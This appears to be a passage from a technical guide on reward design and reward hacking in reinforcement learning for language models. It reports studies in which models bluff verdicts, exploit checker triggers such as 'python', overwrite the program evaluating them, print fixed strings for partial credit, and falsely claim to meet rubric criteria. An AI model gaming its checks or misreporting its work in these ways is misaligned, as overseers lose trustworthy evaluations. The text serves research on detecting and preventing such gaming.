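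RLCR gives a policy little incentive to find the answer to hard questions that it rightly expects to get wrong. A right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. At a confidence of 5%, the difference is only 0.1, compared with 1 under a pass/fail reward.

Accuracy fell only slightly. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

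| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with pass/fail rewards was extremely overconfident. It got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong, and its calibration error and average Brier score were also 0.37. All three match only if it claimed to be almost 100% sure nearly every time. Its calibration error on HotpotQA still fell during training because it became right more often. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose.

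A model that always stated its average accuracy as its confidence would have no calibration error, yet its confidence wouldn't separate its good answers from its bad ones. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model gave a random right answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, after pass/fail training. On mathematics, RLCR matched pass/fail training in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier also reached 0.10 and ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than RLCR (78% of the time against 67%), but it requires running a second large model.

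Part of RLCR's gain came from having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. Prompting the pass/fail model to write one reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered far more than the prompt. RLCR's error on unfamiliar datasets was still 0.21, which is large enough that a user who shows only answers above 75% confidence can't assume that three-quarters of them will be right.

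### When one of the verdicts can't be checked

Abstaining is one example of an option that earns a guaranteed reward while an honest attempt may fail. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a case where the safe option can be a false claim. A model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can check that input. If it answers "correct", no test can confirm it. Any reward for answering "correct" therefore also rewards false positives, where the model gives that answer for a buggy function.

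Suppose the answer "correct" gets a reward of b, a valid counterexample gets r, and p is the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid. On a buggy program, bluffing by answering "correct" always gets b, while honestly attempting a counterexample gets pr on average. Training should preserve honest attempts if pr/b is above 1. With b = 1 and p = 0.735, the value for one of their models, r has to exceed 1.36. At r = 1.2, in a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the bluffs get an average advantage of +0.06 and the attempts −0.06, before dividing by the standard deviation.

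Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in three settings. The first was the programs. The second was logic puzzles in a simple language called Datalog, in which the model says whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. Claiming without proof that it does earned a reward of b. The third was grade-school mathematics with a penalty for wrong answers, where the sure option is "I don't know". A run collapsed if at most 20% of the verdicts that should have been honest were still honest at the end, and survived if at least 60% were. In mathematics, they measured the share of problems the model answered. Sharpened models had first trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and refutations.

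| Task and model | p before training | Nearest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Nearest pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
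| Mathematics, abstaining | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. Many of the entries come from a single run, and the gap for programs, between 0.95 and 2.00, is too wide to locate the threshold. But the prediction used only a success rate measured before training, and nothing was fitted to the results.

Some runs that started with a ratio below 1 recovered. On the two-step puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs, then rose to between 68% and 85%. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model got better at them. Its p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio to about 1.07. A run recovers if p rises far enough before bluffs replace the attempts, which is the race in the title. At a starting ratio of 0.93, one of two runs recovered.

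To confirm that checking was responsible, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a lottery control. It gave an honest verdict the reward r with probability equal to the starting p, whether or not the attempt was valid. The average reward was the same at first, but the model gained nothing by improving. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing, while five of the checked runs stayed honest and two more ended in between.

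The collapsed Datalog models could still tell the cases apart. A simple classifier that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted to the model's internal activations before training still ranked a true "derivable" case above a false one 92% to 99% of the time. This supports calling the behaviour bluffing rather than ignorance.

### Dips, overpayment and a schedule

In runs with ratios just above 1, honesty fell before it rose. The training set also includes correct programs, and updates on those make the verdict "correct" more likely on all programs, including buggy ones. This effect fades once the model gives nearly the same verdict every time on the correct programs, because the rewards within each group then rarely differ. On the two-step puzzles at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty dipped from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering to at least 94%. On programs at 1.25, it fell almost to zero,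 then began to recover and was still rising when training stopped. A designer who watched only the first steps might abandon a reward that would have worked.

The dip disappeared in a run that used only buggy programs. After ten steps, the model recognized 92% of buggy programs, compared with 26% with the mixed set. But by step 30, it also labeled every correct program as buggy.

Rewarding honesty too much has a similar effect. From measurements before training, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that a ratio above about 2.2 would also push the models towards calling correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, those figures were 45% and 52%, so the models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The share of bugs they caught had risen to 93% and 87%, so a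 designer who measured only that would have missed the problem.

These results suggest starting with a high r and cutting it later. The designer first trains under the checker with pr/b above 1, which raises p and lets the dip pass before the cut. The designer then cuts r once p is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the lower r. On the three-step puzzles, sharpening took the place of the high-r phase and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. In three runs at the lower r, the sharpened model stayed at least 67% honest. The original model, trained at that r from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. On the two-step puzzles, a single run with the schedule stayed at least 89% honest after the cut.

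The same rule limits the penalty for wrong answers. Adding λ to every reward gives an abstention a reward of λ and a right answer a reward of 1 + λ, so pr/b is above 1 only while λ is below p/(1 − p). For the mathematics model, which was right 70% of the time, the limit is about 2.3. The collapse at a ratio of 0.78 corresponds to a penalty of about 9, which is the value for a required confidence of 90%. The model stopped answering at that penalty even though it could solve most of the problems, but it kept answering at a penalty of about 3. A designer who wants 90% confidence could therefore start with a small penalty and raise it as the success rate improves.

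Bottman and Oblomkov tested their schedule only on the Datalog puzzles, though, and only with models under 4 billion parameters. They also subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. They calculate that dividing would lower the threshold for the two-step puzzles to r = b, so the limit of 1 may not hold under standard GRPO.

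## How models game pass/fail and graded rewards

A policy that bluffs because bluffing raises its reward is engaged in reward hacking. How much reward a hack can get depends on the type of reward. Under a pass/fail reward, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts receives 1, the same as a perfect answer. Under partial credit, a worthless answer may receive only 0.2, but the policy can usually find one much more easily than a wrong answer that passes a verifier. A reward model's score has no upper limit, so a bad answer can score higher than any good one.

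### One accepted trick under a pass/fail reward

Random verifier errors mostly slow training, because the policy can't learn to trigger them, but it can learn to trigger an error that always occurs on the same recognizable kind of answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a perfect checker for sums of several decimal numbers. Each run used one faulty rule, such as passing every answer that contains a certain word, and lasted 500 steps with 64 new problems per step. The table shows pass@1 on 500 test problems.

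| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting a common format did little harm because the models learned to avoid it. In a more extreme run, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repeated words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both then learned the arithmetic.

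The two keywords did much more damage. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. But once nearly every answer contained it, whole groups passed and GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from, so accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like code and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic step by step, and accuracy collapsed.

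Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. They compute each answer's advantage from the perfect checker's verdicts, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger. In the earlier group of four, where the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, a phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of about +0.58. They trained OLMo 51 times with different three-word triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

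| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A trigger phrase that tended to appear with right answers made the model plateau, whether the phrase was common or rare at the start. A trigger phrase that tended to appear with wrong answers caused a collapse if it was common at the start. If it was rare, the policy learned to solve the problems first and the phrase disappeared.

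How often the trigger produces a pass also matters. When "python" produced a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. Using it would have helped at first, since the models started with a success rate of roughly 20%, but they presumably got better at arithmetic before they learned to exploit it.

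These results limit how much a designer can learn from J. If 5% of wrong answers contain the trigger, J starts at 0.95, which looks excellent, but it falls towards zero as the policy learns the trigger and the false-positive rate rises towards 100%. A checker with a lower error rate at the start can even produce a less accurate model. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, it made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up less accurate, apparently because they learned to aim too high or too low.

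LLM judges have weak spots of this kind even when nobody adds them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a policy on mathematics against a pass/fail judge, using ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty answers. The other five did not collapse, although they used the same judge and settings, so one successful run is poor evidence that a judge is safe. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to reject the outputs that had fooled it. Fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses they had seen on two datasets, and the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42. The median fell only from 168 to 40, so a few runs had produced most of the errors. The repair was incomplete, because a new search found text that the fine-tuned judges still passed 9% to 31% of the time.

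### Which tricks a policy finds

A judge may have many weak spots that a policy never uses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether a designer can predict which one a policy will exploit first. Before training, the researchers measured how often the policy produces a trick and how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of answers per step gives the trick's exposure. If 1% of 256 answers use a trick and the judge accepts it 80% of the time, the trick earns about two rewards per step.

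Their policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced the tricks by itself, so they fine-tuned it to produce 14 known ones at different rates. They then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. It learned to exploit a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first trick it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12. Each trick that came first had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before the exploit took hold.

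Problem difficulty also mattered. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the model. The policy exploited a trick only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and on the easy problems in none. This follows from the GRPO formula, which gives a trick an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only passing answer in a group of eight, but only +0.58 if six of the eight pass. Adding harder problems therefore also raises the advantage of any trick that passes.

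These runs are somewhat artificial because, in most of them, tricks replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Three comparison runs without tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. But exposure also predicted the first exploit in six runs where only two tricks made up 3% to 4% of the examples. The need for several hundred rewards may also explain why models did not exploit the leaky test suites described earlier, where the wrong programs differed from one another.

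Exposure predicts only which exploit the model adopts first. In several runs, a trick that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. Once most responses in a group use the first trick, its reward is no longer above the group's average, so only an approach with a higher acceptance rate becomes more common.

A model that can edit its own tests can pass them without solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that a small model, Phi-4-mini, learned to overwrite the program that evaluated it. It did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Its first efforts to overwrite the program had failed, and it had gone back to ordinary solutions for a while before it succeeded. So when such behavior disappears early in training, developers can't assume that it won't return. In another study, two of eight models learned to tamper with their tests through reinforcement learning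 alone.

### Collecting partial credit without solving the task

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to program in less common languages, normally with an all-or-nothing reward. In two extra runs with Lua, they also gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong output.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Held-out Codeforces problems |
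|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With partial credit, run 1 | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With partial credit, run 2 | 20.2% | 15.6% |

In the outputs the researchers inspected, the models often ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", sometimes calling the program a draft. The drop on LiveCodeBench could be partly luck, since two other all-or-nothing runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The drop on the Codeforces problems is much larger, and its cause is fairly clear from the outputs.

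The reward values explain why the models did this. Suppose an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, runs but prints the wrong output 30% of the time, and crashes 60% of the time. Its average reward is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16, while a program that prints "0" always gets 0.2. The fixed string gets a higher average reward whenever honest attempts crash more than four times as often as they pass. This is most likely at the start of training in an unfamiliar language, when partial credit also looks most useful.

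Lowering the 0.2 would help only in groups that contain a pass, because GRPO's rescaling cancels the change in the others.

OceanCoder gave a reward of 0.4 to a simulation that ran but failed an engineering check, and its model improved. One likely reason is that its policy already passed 73% of the time early in training. In a group with three passes and one such near miss, the average reward is 0.85, so the near miss is well below average and training makes it less likely. The partial credit only reduces the penalty. With a weaker policy, the group average can fall below 0.4, and the same partial credit then makes the failure more likely.

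Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the tests shown in the prompt. The models tended to write those tests' expected outputs directly into the program. Models can also game ratings of individual reasoning steps. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy trained on such ratings that lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers, so much of the gain came from wording.

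### Claiming to meet a rubric

When a judge marks an answer against a list of criteria, the model being trained can earn credit by stating that it has met them. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed this on science questions. They compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, both using a larger teacher model that had access to the criteria. In one, the model was trained on the teacher's finished answers. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

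After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second model's for mentioning the rubric or praising their own correctness, structure or length. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it to give no credit for such claims alone.

| Preparation | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|
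| Imitating finished answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The first model described a derivation without giving it and asserted that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave this answer a perfect score and gave 0.648 to an answer from the second model that contained formulas.

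The teacher had written its answers to satisfy the criteria, so the first model had probably learned some of this language before reinforcement learning began. That would fit the finding that policies exploit what they already produce. The damage varied, though. In the final comparison, a different judge had to quote supporting text before giving credit, and the two methods scored 0.682 and 0.735 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

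Regrading with the same judge worked here because the judge could recognize an empty claim once it was told to look for one. But a better judge can't make up for important criteria missing from the list. In a medical study that Gupta and Joshi report, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge. That share did not grow with a strong judge, but other judges, comparing answers without the list, still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

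### Pushing a reward model's score too far

A reward model is only an approximation of what people prefer, and a policy that raises its score far enough ends up exploiting the approximation's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with a set-up that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also describes:

1. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people and compares pairs of answers.
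2. A smaller "proxy" reward model learns from those comparisons.
3. The policy trains on the proxy's score.
4. The gold model scores the policy's answers, to show whether they really improved.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the gold score peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10, drops to 2.0 at d = 20 and is back to zero at d = 28. Larger proxy models and more comparison data reduced the problem. Larger policies did not over-optimize much more than small ones.

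Later work has reduced over-optimization without removing it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model in repeated rounds, which helped less and less until the benefit levelled off after about three rounds. Larger reward models are not reliably harder to game. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and a hacked one. On average, they preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones. On one type of hack, one model preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs.

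Raw reward-model scores can still produce better models. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used these scores to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests. After a short fine-tuning stage, the model scored 14.3 on the chat benchmark WildBench, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 50.4. Language models grade the WildBench responses, however, and may reward some of the same traits as the reward model. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the score fell from 24.8 to 22.1. These runs evidently stopped well before the collapse that longer training can cause.

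### Whether a threshold or cap prevents gaming

The case for a cap is that the policy gains nothing by pushing a score above it, so training doesn't favor answers whose scores are too high to track quality. This holds only if good answers reach the cap too. Suppose good answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and an empty boast always scores 8. Under raw scores, the boast earns 6 points more on average. With a pass mark of 1, the boast always passes and good answers pass 84% of the time, so the boast's average advantage shrinks to 0.16. With a pass mark of 4, only 2% of good answers pass, so the policy can earn almost no reward except by boasting.

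Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested several limits on the reward-model score while training Gemma2-2B with PPO. They found that a hard ceiling, which left lower scores unchanged, substantially reduced hacking. They also compared ways of rescaling the score. The table shows length-corrected win rates against the starting model, so 50% means no improvement.

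| Reward | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference answer | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping around a running average probably failed because the average rises as the policy learns to game the score, and the limit rises with it. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), keeps the reward below 1, and the reward grows more slowly as an answer's lead x increases. Raising x from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04.

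Another of their curves is close to a hard threshold. It stays near 0 until an answer leads the reference by about 2 points and is near 1 once the lead reaches 4. With this reward, the policy learned slowly at first and began hacking later, so a reward that stops rising does not by itself prevent hacking. The curve's pass mark was high, and as in the example with a pass mark of 4, it mainly rewarded scores in the range where the reward model was least reliable.

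The sigmoid helped less with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because much of its benefit comes from stabilizing PPO's value model, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's normalization may also undo the sigmoid's soft ceiling. If four answers score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference, the sigmoid gives them rewards between 0.982 and 0.999. But after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the highest still gets an advantage of +0.91. A hard cap at 3 would give all four the same reward, so the update would be zero.

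A designer can keep the same reward but stop training from raising it past a chosen point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of a method by Moskovitz and colleagues. The method first trains several policies without a constraint and plots the reward-model score against a more trusted score to find where the trusted score stops improving. It then picks the most conservative of these points and trains a new policy under a constraint that keeps it from going further. This requires a trusted scorer and several training runs used only to find the stopping point.

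*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards with several levels. Reward models often give different scores to equally good answers. For a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one reward model scored six correct names between −1.3 and −19.3, and a wrong one at −18.8. The researchers scored each answer several times, with small parts of the reward model switched off at random, to estimate how uncertain its score was. They then put answers with indistinguishable scores on the same level.

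To build in a flaw that a policy could exploit, researchers trained reward models on data in which 10% or 20% of the training comparisons favoured hedging words such as "possibly". At 20%, a policy trained on the raw score hedged increasingly and became worse at following instructions. A policy trained on levels hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions. Clipping the extreme scores worked well at 10% but very badly at 20%. With four existing reward models, levels gave clearly better results than raw scores in 10 of 24 comparisons and no clear loss in the other 14, with three runs each.

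This supports discarding small score differences, but it doesn't test pass/fail rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues tried a two-level version, split at the median score, on a fixed set of answers, but did not train a policy on it. With one reward model, the two-level version ranked good answers above bad ones 68% of the time, compared with 99% for the raw score and 97% for the levels. Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared hard thresholds with the full score in training, but their overlap score was exact, so the policy had no scoring errors to exploit.

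No one seems to have trained the same policy on raw, capped and thresholded scores from one reward model and measured the gaming under each. Until someone does, the best-supported way to handle a score that a policy might game is to cap it within the range that good answers reach and keep the differences below the cap.

### What to monitor

Gaming can also have effects beyond the task, since MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned to game its programming tests went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. The training reward alone won't reveal the problem, because it rises whether the policy is improving or cheating. A designer can watch four other things:

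- A second, stricter grader's score on held-out prompts. It should not share the training judge's weak spots, and choosing a different judge does not guarantee that. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together carry only about as much independent information as two.
- The gap between that score and the training reward. A gap can come from harmless leniency, as with the leaky tests. It is more worrying if it widens while the stricter score stalls or falls.
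- The length of answers and the share that are empty or nearly identical. The collapsed judge-trained runs mostly produced empty answers, while several of the failed runs by Fu and colleagues produced answers two to four times as long as the starting model's.
- Each part of the reward separately. In *Agnostics*, the income from partial credit rose faster than the income from solved problems, which a single total would have hidden.

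Someone also has to read the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends logging each attempt in full, because the reward doesn't record how the model earned it. Automatic signals can help choose which attempts to read. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how early in its reasoning a model can produce an answer that passes. In its experiments, this measure rose sharply when a model began to use a loophole, and stayed flat or fell in models that solved the problems properly.

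Developers can audit a policy for known tricks before training by sampling its answers and estimating how often it produces each trick. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 answers for this, about 5% of the number sampled in one of their training runs. The audit can't replace monitoring because it covers only known tricks.

If the stricter score starts to fall, the designer can return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the grader before continuing. The designer can also use a trusted checker for some of the training steps, but may have to use it often. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using the perfect checker for one step in ten was enough to get past a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.
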